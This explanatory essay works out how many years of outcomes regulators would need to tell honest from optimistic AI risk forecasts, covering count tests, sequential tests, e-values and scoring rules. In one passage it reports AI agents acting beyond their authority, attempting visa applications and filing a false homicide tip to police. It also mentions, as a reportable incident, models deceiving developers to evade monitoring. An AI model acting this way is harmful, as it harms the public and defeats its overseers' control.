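# How many years of scoring it takes to tell honest from optimistic AI risk forecasts

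## The proposal to score developers' risk forecasts

A risk forecast is a stated probability that a defined harmful event will happen by a set date. Several recent proposals would use such forecasts to regulate frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. Only a few companies train these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Either the company or an outside assessor would estimate the probability that a model contributes to a disaster, and the government would step in when the estimate rose too high. This works only if the estimates are roughly right, so somebody has to check them against events. With few developers and few events each year, a company that understates its risk may look as accurate as an honest one for a long time, and how long can mostly be calculated.

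### Why a regulator might want numbers

In most existing safety commitments, a company promises to add a safeguard once a model can do some dangerous thing. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) argues that this may come too late, because demonstrated capabilities can be a poor proxy for danger and a dangerous change may already have happened in some ability nobody measured. A risk forecast can rise before any test shows a problem. It also fits into a cost-benefit calculation, since a regulator weighing an expensive pause needs to know how likely the harm is as well as how bad. Abaluck leaves the exact thresholds to later work, but says that a chance above 10% of an extinction event within the next year would clearly call for immediate action.

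Other schemes also depend on risk estimates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which third-party assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In that example, the cap cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are illustrative judgments. Such a cap can't operate until someone estimates each company's risk.

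### Why catastrophes cannot check the forecasts

Suppose two assessors look at the same company, and one puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty incident at 0.1% while the other puts it at 1%. The chance of ten years without an incident is 99% if the first is right and 90% if the second is. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from ten such years about which assessor to believe, even though their estimates differ tenfold. An incident would help tell the two estimates apart, but the scheme exists to prevent one.

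Abaluck's answer is to have the same forecasters also predict more frequent "validation events". His list includes model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, signs of autonomous replication, and results on tests of persuasion. Some of these resemble what a regulator fears much more than others. Release dates and benchmark scores resolve often, but a forecaster could predict them well and still be badly wrong about biological weapons. A developer also has little reason to bias a benchmark forecast, unlike one that might trigger a pause. Security incidents are closer to the regulator's concern, but they are rarer. The proposal assumes that forecasts of small events show how far to trust forecasts of large ones, and Abaluck himself lists forecasts of intermediate events among the steps that still need validation.

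Whatever the event, he wants the forecast to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two prediction markets where traders bet on outcomes. Each forecast has to fix five components. His example concerns a hypothetical OpenAI model:

1. The condition: OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general API access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.
2. The outcome and its severity: an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people.
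3. The deadline: June 1, 2029.
4. The scope: human deaths anywhere in the world.
5. The causal role of the model: access to GPT-7 was a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor.

The deadline and the scope are easy to settle. The condition is harder, because if OpenAI ships the model *with* the safeguards, nobody can score the forecast. The number of scored outcomes will therefore be smaller than the number of conditional forecasts. Experts could also argue for years after an incident about whether the causal clause was met.

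Real incidents also tend to take forms that nobody wrote a contract for. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed several actions by its AI agents that month, including attempts to apply for visas on a State Department website and a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. No one would have thought to define the homicide tip in advance. A usable definition would have to be broader, such as "a developer confirms an unauthorized action by one of its agents on a government system." But broad definitions bring back some of the disputes that the five components were meant to remove.

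### Whose forecasts Abaluck would score

Abaluck's scheme scores AI "evaluators", forecasting systems that a government or outside agency would build on top of frontier models, rather than developers' own reports. Each lab would have to give the evaluators read-only access to its code, its researchers' notes and the records of its training runs. Each evaluator would independently forecast dangerous events one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Abaluck gives the job to outsiders because companies would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and so have too little incentive to reduce the risk.

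Abaluck's evidence that AI systems can forecast well enough comes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions. The best models of 2025–26 did about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. The questions are general and answered without inside information, so the results are weak evidence of how well an evaluator inside a lab would judge that lab's risks. He wants evaluators to demonstrate their accuracy against human forecasters before any regulator relies on them.

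Having developers state the probabilities themselves would be simpler and would avoid giving a lab's secrets to an outside system. The arithmetic of rare events is the same in both versions. But it matters a great deal for scoring that several evaluators would forecast the same events at the same lab, while a developer reporting on itself would be the only forecaster on its own questions.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

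The main U.S. legislative vehicle is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its July 22 text does not require a numeric risk estimate. It mentions probability only in its definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. A developer or auditor could do that weighing entirely in words.

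The bill would still produce some of the data needed for scoring. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. Commerce would therefore have dated outcomes but no stated probabilities to compare them with. The department could set the format of the reports, which might allow it to request probabilities, though the bill does not mention this. Outsiders would have trouble scoring forecasts because the yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

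The bill also prohibits a developer from knowingly giving a false impression of its risk assessments in the transparency report that accompanies a new model, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere and reasonable underestimate would not break this rule. A long record of underestimates would help show whether the next one was still reasonable.

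None of this is law. Lau and colleagues write that Anthropic circulated a rival draft in October that would let a court block a model only over a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of specified harms, which is again a verbal standard. Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of any AI legislation after that as unclear. If the outgoing Congress does not pass a bill, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

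### Reporters, errors and scores

A *reporter* is a developer that states probabilities for someone to score later. A *scorable event* is one that the parties define in advance, precisely enough for everyone to agree whether it happened by the deadline. An *honest reporter* states probabilities that match the true rates on average. An *optimistic reporter* states probabilities that are systematically too low. The term covers both intent and error, because outcomes alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. The *optimism factor*, k, is the true probability divided by the stated one, so a k of 1 is honest and a k of 3 means that the risk is three times what the developer stated. The *expected count* is the sum of the probabilities in all of a reporter's forecasts, which is the number of events to expect if the forecasts are right.

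A regulator who wants to catch optimistic reporters needs a rule, such as "investigate any developer with three or more events in two years". Such a rule can flag an honest reporter who had bad luck or miss an optimistic one who had good luck. Its *false alarm rate* is the chance that it flags an honest reporter, and its *power* is the chance that it flags an optimistic reporter with a given k. Loosening the rule to catch more optimistic reporters also flags more honest ones. If the rule is already well chosen, reducing false alarms while increasing power requires more forecasts and outcomes.

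A scoring rule is the usual way to grade a probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. Two are in common use, and for both a lower score is better.

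The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if nothing happens and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens.

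The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what actually happened:

The log score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A 10% forecast scores −ln 0.90 = 0.105 if the event doesn't happen and −ln 0.10 = 2.303 if it does.

Reporters minimize their expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is q and the reporter states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The reporter controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel call the first term the entropy and the second the divergence, and the expected score under every proper scoring rule splits this way.

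*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the guarantee assumes a forecaster who maximizes expected utility and, in the basic version, cares only about the score. A developer facing a possible pause cares about much more than its score. If the true risk is 10% and the developer reports 3.3%, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.067², or 0.0044. A regulator could attach money to the score, but even at a billion dollars per point, the understatement would cost the developer only $4.4 million per forecast on average, while a developer that honestly reported 10% would owe $810 million whenever the event happened. Fines on that scale would punish bad luck far more than dishonesty. It seems more realistic to treat the score as evidence about a developer than as its incentive to be honest.

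### The reference case

To put numbers on the problem, imagine five developers, each forecasting four types of scorable event every year. The true probability of each event is 10% a year. Each developer then has 0.4 events a year on average, and the five together have two. The simplest version treats all the events as independent. The true rates stay fixed, and only the stated probabilities change with the degree of optimism:

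| Optimism factor (k) | Stated probability per event | Expected count per developer per year | Expected count for all five per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 10% | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

So a developer with k = 3 in effect forecasts about one event every seven and a half years, but will have one every two and a half years on average.

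### Honesty, accuracy and safety

Scores invite people to mix up three different questions about developers.

One question is whether a developer's forecasts match its own outcomes, such as whether a developer that stated an expected count of 0.4 events a year had roughly that many. This is the question about honesty, and answering it doesn't require comparing the developer with anyone else.

Proper scoring rules are also well suited to judging which of two forecasters of the *same* events is better. The standard method, as Waghmare and Ziegel describe it, is to average each forecaster's scores over the same outcomes and prefer the lower average. Abaluck's evaluators could be compared this way. Over a short record, though, luck largely decides the result. Suppose an honest forecaster and an optimist with k = 3 both predict the four events at a single developer in the reference case. The chance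 of a year with no events is 0.9⁴, or 66%. In such a year the honest forecaster's four Brier scores add up to 0.04 and the optimist's to 0.004, so the optimist wins. One event reverses the order, at 0.84 against 0.94, but only about one year in three has any events.

The remaining question is which developer is safer, meaning which has the lower true rate of events. A developer with a high rate can still forecast it honestly.

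A developer's raw score depends on how safe it is as well as how honest it is. If two developers have true risks of 2% and 10% per event, and each states its risk exactly, the divergence is zero for both and only the entropy is left. The entropy is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the safer developer and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the riskier one, so the safer developer's score is more than four times better even though both were equally honest. The logarithmic score gives the same order, 0.098 against 0.325.

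If the safer developer states a risk of 0.67% when the true risk is 2%, an optimism factor of 3, its expected Brier score rises only from 0.0196 to 0.0198. That is still far better than the expected score of the honest developer whose risk is 10%. A ranking by raw scores would therefore put the company that understates its risk threefold well above the one that reports its risk exactly, and more years of data would make that ranking more certain.

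ForecastBench handles a similar problem by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the question, which it can estimate because many forecasters answer the same questions. Developers reporting on themselves each answer different questions. When only one company has forecast its own security incidents, a poor score could mean bad forecasting or a riskier company. A regulator can still compare the number of events at each developer with the number its forecasts implied.

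## How many years of outcomes a test needs

A regulator can test a developer's forecasts by comparing the number of events they predict with the number that happen. Suppose the forecasts over several years add up to three expected events, and seven happen. If the forecasts were right, seven or more events would happen by chance about one time in 30. Whether the regulator should act on that result depends on how many honest developers it is willing to accuse. The calculations below use the conventional limits of a false alarm rate of at most 5% and a power of at least 80%.

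### One developer and one planned test

When a developer makes many forecasts that each have a small probability, the number of events roughly follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution depends only on its mean m, and the chance of exactly n events is e^(−m) × mⁿ / n!. For an honest reporter, the mean is the expected count it stated. For an optimistic reporter, the mean is k times larger. A regulator can design a test in three steps:

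1. Calculate the expected count for the whole period.
2. Find the smallest cut-off that an honest reporter would reach at most 5% of the time.
3. Work out how often an optimistic reporter would reach that cut-off. If the answer is below 80%, try a longer period.

The reference-case developer with k = 3 forecasts 0.13 events a year, but its true rate is 0.4. Over ten years, it forecasts 1.33 events. An honest reporter with that forecast would have three or more events 15% of the time, and four or more 4.6% of the time, so the cut-off has to be four. The optimistic developer's true mean over the ten years is 4, so it has a 57% chance of reaching the cut-off. This chance, the test's power, first reaches 80% after almost 23 years, when the forecast is 3.0 events, the cut-off is seven and the true mean is 9.1.

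The table below shows the results of the same search for other degrees of optimism. The last two columns use the same k but rarer events.

| Optimism factor (k) | Cut-off (events) | Truly expected events needed | Years if each event has a true yearly probability of 10% | Years at 5% | Years at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 18.1 | 45 | 91 | 453 |
| 3 | 7 | 9.1 | 23 | 45 | 227 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 14 | 28 | 138 |
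| 10 | 2 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 15 | 75 |

With four yes-or-no forecasts a year, the exact distribution of the count is binomial, which is slightly narrower than the Poisson approximation. If the regulator tests only at the end of a full year, the exact calculation gives 45, 23, 14 and 8 years for the four rows at 10%, so the approximation makes little difference to the results.

Power doesn't rise smoothly with time, though, because the cut-off has to be a whole number. With a cut-off of six, a regulator who stopped after 78 forecasts (19.5 years) could catch 80% of developers with k = 3. Half a year later, at 80 forecasts, an honest reporter would reach six events 5.1% of the time, so the cut-off would have to rise to seven and power would fall to 70%.

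A short formula reproduces most of the table. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever its mean. Call the truly expected number of events M, so that the stated count is M/k. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the two square roots must differ by about (1.645 + 0.842)/2, or 1.24. Solving for M gives

M ≈ (1.24 / (1 − 1/√k))²

which comes to 18 events for k = 2, 8.7 for k = 3 and 3.3 for k = 10. It also shows how quickly the task gets harder when the optimism is mild. A developer whose risk is one and a half times what it stated needs about 46 truly expected events, or 115 years. For k = 1.1, the answer is almost 1,800 years.

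In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) object to testing whether stated probabilities are exactly right, because no forecaster is perfect and with a large enough sample the test would reject anyone. At 0.4 events a year, a regulator would never have a sample that large, and would be much more likely to miss a serious understatement of risk than to penalize a trivial one.

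Lai and colleagues also describe a more general test, which Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Philip Dawid published in 1993. It takes the number of events minus the expected count, divides by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all forecasts, and compares the result with a normal distribution. It allows each forecast to depend on what happened before, as a real developer's forecasts would. But the normal distribution is a poor approximation when the expected count is tiny, so the exact count is safer. If a developer states 1% on each of 20 forecasts, this test at the 5% level would flag the developer after a single event, and an honest developer would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

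### Why events matter more than forecasts

The best way to weigh evidence between two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcomes are under one than under the other. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work. If a developer gives every event the same probability, the likelihood ratio over a fixed period depends only on how many events occur, so no other test with the same false alarm rate can have more power than counting them.

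The ratio also shows how much each outcome contributes. Suppose the regulator compares a stated probability of 3.3% with a suspected 10%. An event multiplies the ratio in favor of optimism by 3, and a forecast with no event multiplies it by 0.90/0.967, or 0.93. Offsetting one event therefore takes about 15 forecasts without an event, or almost four years of forecasts from one developer.

A regulator can't speed up the test by asking for more forecasts of rarer events. If a developer forecasts 400 events a year, each with a true probability of 0.1%, only 0.4 of them will happen per year on average, so the test would take as long as it does with four forecasts at 10%.

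Research on banks shows the same pattern. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, calculated how many daily observations a regulator needs to catch a bank that understates its largest losses. In their method, only days when the loss exceeds a high threshold are informative. Raising the threshold from one that losses exceed 5% of the time to one they exceed 0.1% of the time often increased the number of days needed more than fiftyfold. A bank at least produces an observation every trading day. To shorten the test for AI developers, a regulator would have to define events that happen more often, or combine results from several developers and event types.

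### What a record without events can show

Many developers will have no events for years. If the true expected number of events over a period is M, the chance of seeing none is e^(−M). That chance falls to 5% when M is about 3, so T years without an event rule out, at 95% confidence, any true rate above 3/T events a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Five years without an event rule out rates above 0.6 events a year, and ten rule out rates above 0.3.

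The developer that states 3.3% for each of four yearly events should average 0.13 events a year if it is honest. If its true risk were three times the stated one, it would average 0.4 events a year, and 7.5 years without an event would rule this out. Ruling out twice the stated risk would take 11 years without an event. But even an honest developer may have an event before then. Its chance of having none is 37% over 7.5 years and 22% over 11.

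After one or more events, the regulator needs a different rule for clearing a developer. It could clear a developer of a threefold understatement if a count as low as the developer's would occur at most 5% of the time when the true risk was three times the stated risk. In the reference case, an honest developer would need seven to eight years to have an 80% chance of passing. Clearing it of a twofold understatement would take more than 20 years.

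Clearing an honest developer of k = 3 takes seven and a half years, while catching a developer with k = 3 takes 23. Both tests need a *stated* expected count of about three events. An honest developer states the full 0.4 events a year, but a developer with k = 3 states only a third of its risk, so its understatement makes the test take about three times as long.

A record without incidents also provides no evidence about risks that are too rare to have shown up. Oestmann and Dickhaus prove a similar result for banks. For any number of observations and any factor, there are possible losses that a bank could understate by that factor with almost no chance that the test would detect it. In their construction, the understated loss comes from an outcome so unlikely that it probably won't occur during the test. An AI developer's catastrophic risks could also come from outcomes this unlikely.

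### How much a developer could understate and escape

A regulator may have only five or ten years of data. We can fix the number of years, keep the true risk at 10% per event, and calculate how far a developer could understate that risk and still have a better than even chance of passing the 5% test.

After five years, the developer could state any risk above about 1.8%, an optimism factor (k) of up to 5.5. After ten years, it could state a risk as low as 3.5% (k = 2.9). Even after 20 years, it could state about half its true risk.

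For example, a developer that states a 2% risk in each of its 20 forecasts over five years has a stated expected count of 0.4 events. The cut-off is then three events, because an honest developer would have two or more 6% of the time. If the true risk is 10%, five times what the developer stated, it would reach the cut-off 32% of the time and pass about two times out of three.

These figures assume that the regulator passes a developer by default. After five years, a pass is weak evidence about the accuracy of the developer's forecasts, so passing doesn't mean the forecasts are probably right.

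### Checking every year, and checking five developers

So far we have assumed that the regulator tests once, at a date fixed in advance. In practice it would test every year, since nobody would wait 23 years to check whether a developer was understating its risk. But each extra test raises the chance that an honest developer fails one through bad luck.

Suppose the regulator applies the 5% test to a developer's whole record at the end of every year and flags the developer the first time it fails. In the reference case, an honest developer has at most a 5% chance of failing any single yearly test, but a 9.8% chance of failing at least once in ten years.

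Testing several developers also raises the chance of a false accusation. If five honest developers each face one test with a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, the chance of accusing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With yearly tests over ten years, the chance of at least one false accusation among the five is about 40%.

The simplest remedy for five developers is to test each at the 1% level, which keeps the combined false alarm rate just under 5% but lengthens the wait for 80% power against k = 3 from 23 years to 34. Whether the longer wait is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to. A regulator might reasonably accept one needless inquiry in several years if a flag only leads to a closer look at the developer's methods, but the stricter level is easier to justify if a flag leads to a pause in deployment.

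### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that turns repeated looking into an advantage. The regulator keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1, and stops as soon as the ratio crosses one of two boundaries. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, Wald's boundaries are approximately:

- 0.80/0.05 = 16, at which the regulator flags the developer
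- 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, at which the regulator clears it

Each event multiplies the ratio by k, and each quiet forecast reduces it slightly. The expected waiting time follows from how fast the logarithm of the ratio grows. Consider a period in which one event is truly expected. On average the events add ln k to the logarithm. The quiet forecasts subtract about 1 − 1/k, the difference between the true and the stated expected count. The information per truly expected event is therefore

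ln k − 1 + 1/k

or 0.19 for k = 2, 0.43 for k = 3 and 1.40 for k = 10. When the test ends, the logarithm averages about 0.80 × ln 16 + 0.20 × ln 0.21 = 1.91 for an optimistic developer. Dividing 1.91 by the information per event gives the average number of truly expected events before a decision:

| Optimism factor (k) | Truly expected events, on average | Average years in the reference case | Years for the single planned test |
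|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 11 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 7.5 |

The real averages are somewhat longer, because a single event multiplies the ratio by k and can push it well past 16. Allowing for the largest possible overshoot, the averages are at most 32, 16 and 7 years. Wald's test is still quicker on average than the planned test. An honest developer gets a decision sooner, and in the reference case a test against k = 3 typically clears it in three to four years.

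The saving comes with two weaknesses. The first is that the test clears some optimistic developers by luck, as any test with 80% power must. If a developer with k = 3 goes five and a half years without an event, the ratio falls below 0.21 and the regulator clears the developer. About one in ten developers with k = 3 would go that long without an event.

The other weakness is that the regulator has to choose k in advance. If it designs the test for k = 3, the ratio tends to rise only when the developer's true factor is above about 1.8. If the true factor is 1.5, the ratio will tend to fall, and the regulator will usually clear a developer that is understating its risk by a third.

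### E-values, which allow a look at any time

Wald's guarantee assumes that the regulator follows the stopping rule, but a regulator might stop early because of a scandal or continue past the planned end. E-values limit the false alarm rate in either case. In *E-backtesting*, Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025) developed them into a method for checking banks' risk forecasts, and note that Wald's work essentially used e-values already.

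Ruodu Wang, writing in *ERCIM News* in 2026, describes an e-value as the payoff of a fair bet against the claim that the forecasts are adequate. If the claim is true, a one-dollar bet returns at most one dollar on average. A developer that states a 3.3% chance of an event is in effect offering odds at which a one-dollar bet on the event returns $30. That bet breaks even on average if the true probability is 3.3%, but returns $3 on average if it is 10%.

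The regulator starts with one imaginary dollar and stakes part of it on every event. Staking everything would be a mistake, since the first quiet forecast would leave it with nothing. Oestmann and Dickhaus derive the stake that makes the money grow fastest when the true probability is q and the stated one is p. It is the fraction (q − p)/(1 − p), which here is 6.9%. The rest stays in the regulator's pocket. The rules are then:

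- If the event happens, the money triples.
- If it doesn't, the money shrinks by 6.9%.

These are the same multipliers as in Wald's test, so the regulator's money equals Wald's likelihood ratio. Unlike Wald's test, this one has no lower boundary, and the regulator doesn't need to plan when to stop. If the forecasts are honest, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, by a result Jean Ville proved in 1939. A regulator that flags a developer only when the money reaches $20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often it checks and whenever it stops.

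In this example, four events would be enough if they came within the first 23 forecasts (a little under six years), and five would be enough if they came within the first 39 (just under ten years). A test planned in advance for the ten-year mark would need only four. Being free to look at any time requires more evidence, including this extra event.

Simulations by Oestmann and Dickhaus show more generally how much data a test needs. In one of their cases, each loss either happens or doesn't, and the forecaster understates its probability by a constant factor. This is the same problem as testing a developer's forecasts. The next table converts their sample sizes for 80% power at a threshold of 20 into the number of events expected under the true probability. It uses a factor of 3.3 instead of 3 because 3.3 is the nearest factor they simulated.

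| Optimism factor (k) | Planned test: truly expected events | E-value test: truly expected events | Years, planned test | Years, e-value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.1 | 23.1 | 45 | 58 |
| 3.3 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 20 | 26 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 10 |

The e-value test allows looking at the results at any time, but it needs between about an eighth and a third more data than the planned test. At the point where the planned test has 80% power against k = 2, the e-value test has about 70%. But when it does catch a developer, it often does so earlier. For a regulator that will look every year, the e-value test seems worth the extra data, because the planned test loses its 5% guarantee as soon as someone looks early and acts on the result.

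Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would shorten the wait for k = 2 from 58 years to 27. Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend that threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, following a rule that the statistician Glenn Shafer proposed. In their simulations of correct forecasts for normally distributed losses, the money crossed 3.5 within 1,000 observations only 3.7% of the time. But those simulations used bets that shrink to zero when past losses give no reason to suspect the forecasts.

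With a fixed bet on yes-or-no events, the threshold is much less safe. An event doubles the money when k = 2, so the money is between $3.50 and $7 when it crosses the threshold. An honest developer therefore has a 14% to 29% chance (1/7 to 1/3.5) of eventually crossing it. A regulator could still use such a threshold as an early warning. Wang and colleagues suggest alarm levels at 2, 5 and 10, with a stronger response at each higher level. These levels guarantee only that the probability of a false alarm is at most 50%, 20% and 10%, respectively.

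The regulator also has to decide how much to bet without knowing k. Wang and colleagues estimate the best stake from past outcomes, which works when a bank supplies a new outcome every trading day. Even then, small understatements are hard to detect. In one of their simulations, a forecaster understated a loss threshold by 10%, and the money grew tenfold within 500 trading days only 4.5% of the time. A developer with one event every two and a half years would supply almost no data for the estimate. The regulator could instead divide its dollar equally among bets designed for k = 2, 3, 5 and 10 and add up the winnings. If k is actually 3, splitting the dollar delays detection by an average of at most ln 4/0.43 events expected at the true rate, which is about three events, or another eight years.

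Related methods compare two forecasters of the same events. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to test whether one forecaster is better than another. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) bounds the difference between two forecasters' average scores, with limits that remain valid whenever they are checked. Either method would suit Abaluck's evaluators. When a developer reports on itself, the regulator has to bet against the stated probabilities directly.

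Betting is also harder to game than a running count. Suppose a developer with a true risk of 10% states 20% for its first five years. It builds up a surplus of two expected events and can then understate its risk for years before its total looks suspicious. Wang and colleagues discuss the same trick at banks. They counter it by setting the stake using only a recent window of data, such as the last 250 or 500 days, so that old cautious forecasts stop counting. The 5% guarantee also holds if the regulator sees each forecast before choosing its stake, so it can bet nothing while the forecasts look high and start betting when they drop.

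## Brier and logarithmic scores on rare events

So far the regulator has only counted events. Forecasting tournaments usually add up scores instead. The right score can shorten the wait, but only if the developer's forecasts have different probabilities. If they all have the same probability, adding up scores is equivalent to counting events.

### When every forecast has the same probability

Suppose a developer states the same probability p for every event, and the regulator suspects that a higher probability q is right. After n forecasts and x events, the regulator can work out the total score that each number would have earned. The total for p minus the total for q is

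Brier: 2x(q − p) − n(q² − p²)

Logarithmic: x ln(q/p) − (n − x) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For a given number of forecasts, both differences depend only on x and rise with it. Each is zero at a break-even frequency of events, above which the higher forecast scores better. Under the Brier score, the break-even frequency is the ordinary average of the two forecasts, (p + q)/2. Under the logarithmic score, when both probabilities are small, it is close to their logarithmic mean, (q − p)/ln(q/p), which is always below the ordinary average. For forecasts of 3.3% and 10%, the break-even frequencies are 6.7% under the Brier score and 6.1% under the logarithmic score.

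The gap occasionally matters. In 20 years, a developer in the reference case makes 80 forecasts. If five events happen, the frequency is 6.25%, so the 10% forecast wins on the logarithmic score and the 3.3% forecast wins on Brier. A regulator who accused every developer whose stated 3.3% lost to 10% would get these results:

| Score | Events needed to accuse | Honest developers accused | Developers with k = 3 caught |
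|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 6 | 5.1% | 82% |
| Logarithmic | 5 | 13% | 91% |

The logarithmic score looks more powerful here only because its cut-off is lower. If the regulator first fixes the false alarm rate and then chooses the required score difference, both scores have the same cut-off and the same power. The waiting times calculated by counting events therefore apply to either score.

### A comparison of earthquake forecasts

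Serafini, Naylor and colleagues studied the same problem in seismology in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021). They imagined 10,000 bins, each covering a small area and a range of magnitudes over a fixed period, in which an earthquake either happens or doesn't. One forecast gives every bin a probability of 0.1% and a second forecast gives a third of that, so the forecasts predict 10 and 3.3 events. A reference-case developer with k = 3 would need 25 years to produce the same expected counts.

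Their method calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true event rate and converts it into an interval for the expected score difference. It ranks one forecast above the other only if the whole score-difference interval favors that forecast, and otherwise leaves them unranked.

| | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Events needed to prefer the 0.1% forecast | 13 or more | 12 or more |
| Events needed to prefer the lower forecast | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
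| Chance of preferring the 0.1% forecast when it is true | 21% | 30% |
| Chance of no verdict when it is true | 79% | 70% |
| Chance of preferring the lower forecast when it is true | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of no verdict when it is true | 85% | 85% |

The difference between 21% and 30% comes from the break-even frequencies, which correspond to 6.67 events under Brier and 6.07 under the logarithmic score. After 12 events, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 6.2, so the interval excludes the logarithmic break-even value but not the Brier one. The logarithmic score's whole advantage comes from years in which exactly 12 events happen.

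A regulator could detect the understatement far more often than either score did in the study by applying a simple cut-off of eight events to the same data. Eight or more events would happen only 2% of the time if the lower forecast were right, but 78% of the time if the 0.1% forecast were right. Serafini and colleagues' method is stricter because it requires evidence that the higher forecast is closer to the truth than the lower one. To accuse a developer of optimism, a regulator only needs evidence that the stated risk is too low.

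### Scores that pay forecasters relative to each other

Serafini and colleagues were mainly interested in a third score, the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to rank competing forecasts. Each forecaster stakes one unit on each bin and divides it between "event" and "no event" according to its stated probability. The forecasters who put money on the actual outcome then share the pot. If forecaster i states pᵢ, the average statement is p̄ and the true probability is q, the expected profit is

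(pᵢ − p̄)(q − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

When the group's average is too high, the second bracket is negative, so a forecaster profits by going below the average. Suppose the true risk is 10% and three forecasters state 20%, 10% and 3.3%, which average 11.1%. The honest forecaster expects a profit of 0.00125 per bin, while the one who understates the risk threefold expects 0.00875, seven times as much. Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is improper whenever three or more forecasters take part.

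The score is proper when it compares exactly two forecasters, but seismologists had also used it to compare each forecast separately with a common reference forecast, which makes it improper again. In the 10,000-bin example, Serafini and colleagues set the reference at five times the true probability. The score then ranked a forecast of one third of the true probability higher 33% of the time, and ranked the true forecast higher less than 0.01% of the time.

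A regulator could use this score only for forecasters who predict the same events, such as Abaluck's outside evaluators. If most of them overstated the risk, the score would reward an evaluator who understated it.

Prizes for the top-ranked forecaster have a similar effect. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes evidence that forecasters who care about rank usually want to state more extreme probabilities than they believe. For a rare event, this would usually mean stating a probability closer to zero. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, is not proper either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest as saying he had structured his answers to maximize his chance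 of winning. Paying each evaluator according to its own Brier or logarithmic score avoids the problem, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the others' scores.

### When the probabilities differ

A developer might put the chance of a minor security breach at 10% and the chance of a stolen model at 0.1%. The choice of score matters because the Brier and logarithmic scores weight these two kinds of event differently.

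*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the difference between two forecasts' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a test based on it has the most power possible between two fixed hypotheses. In the paper's simulations, when the outcomes of interest were far out in the tail, a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score had much more power than tests based on scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes.

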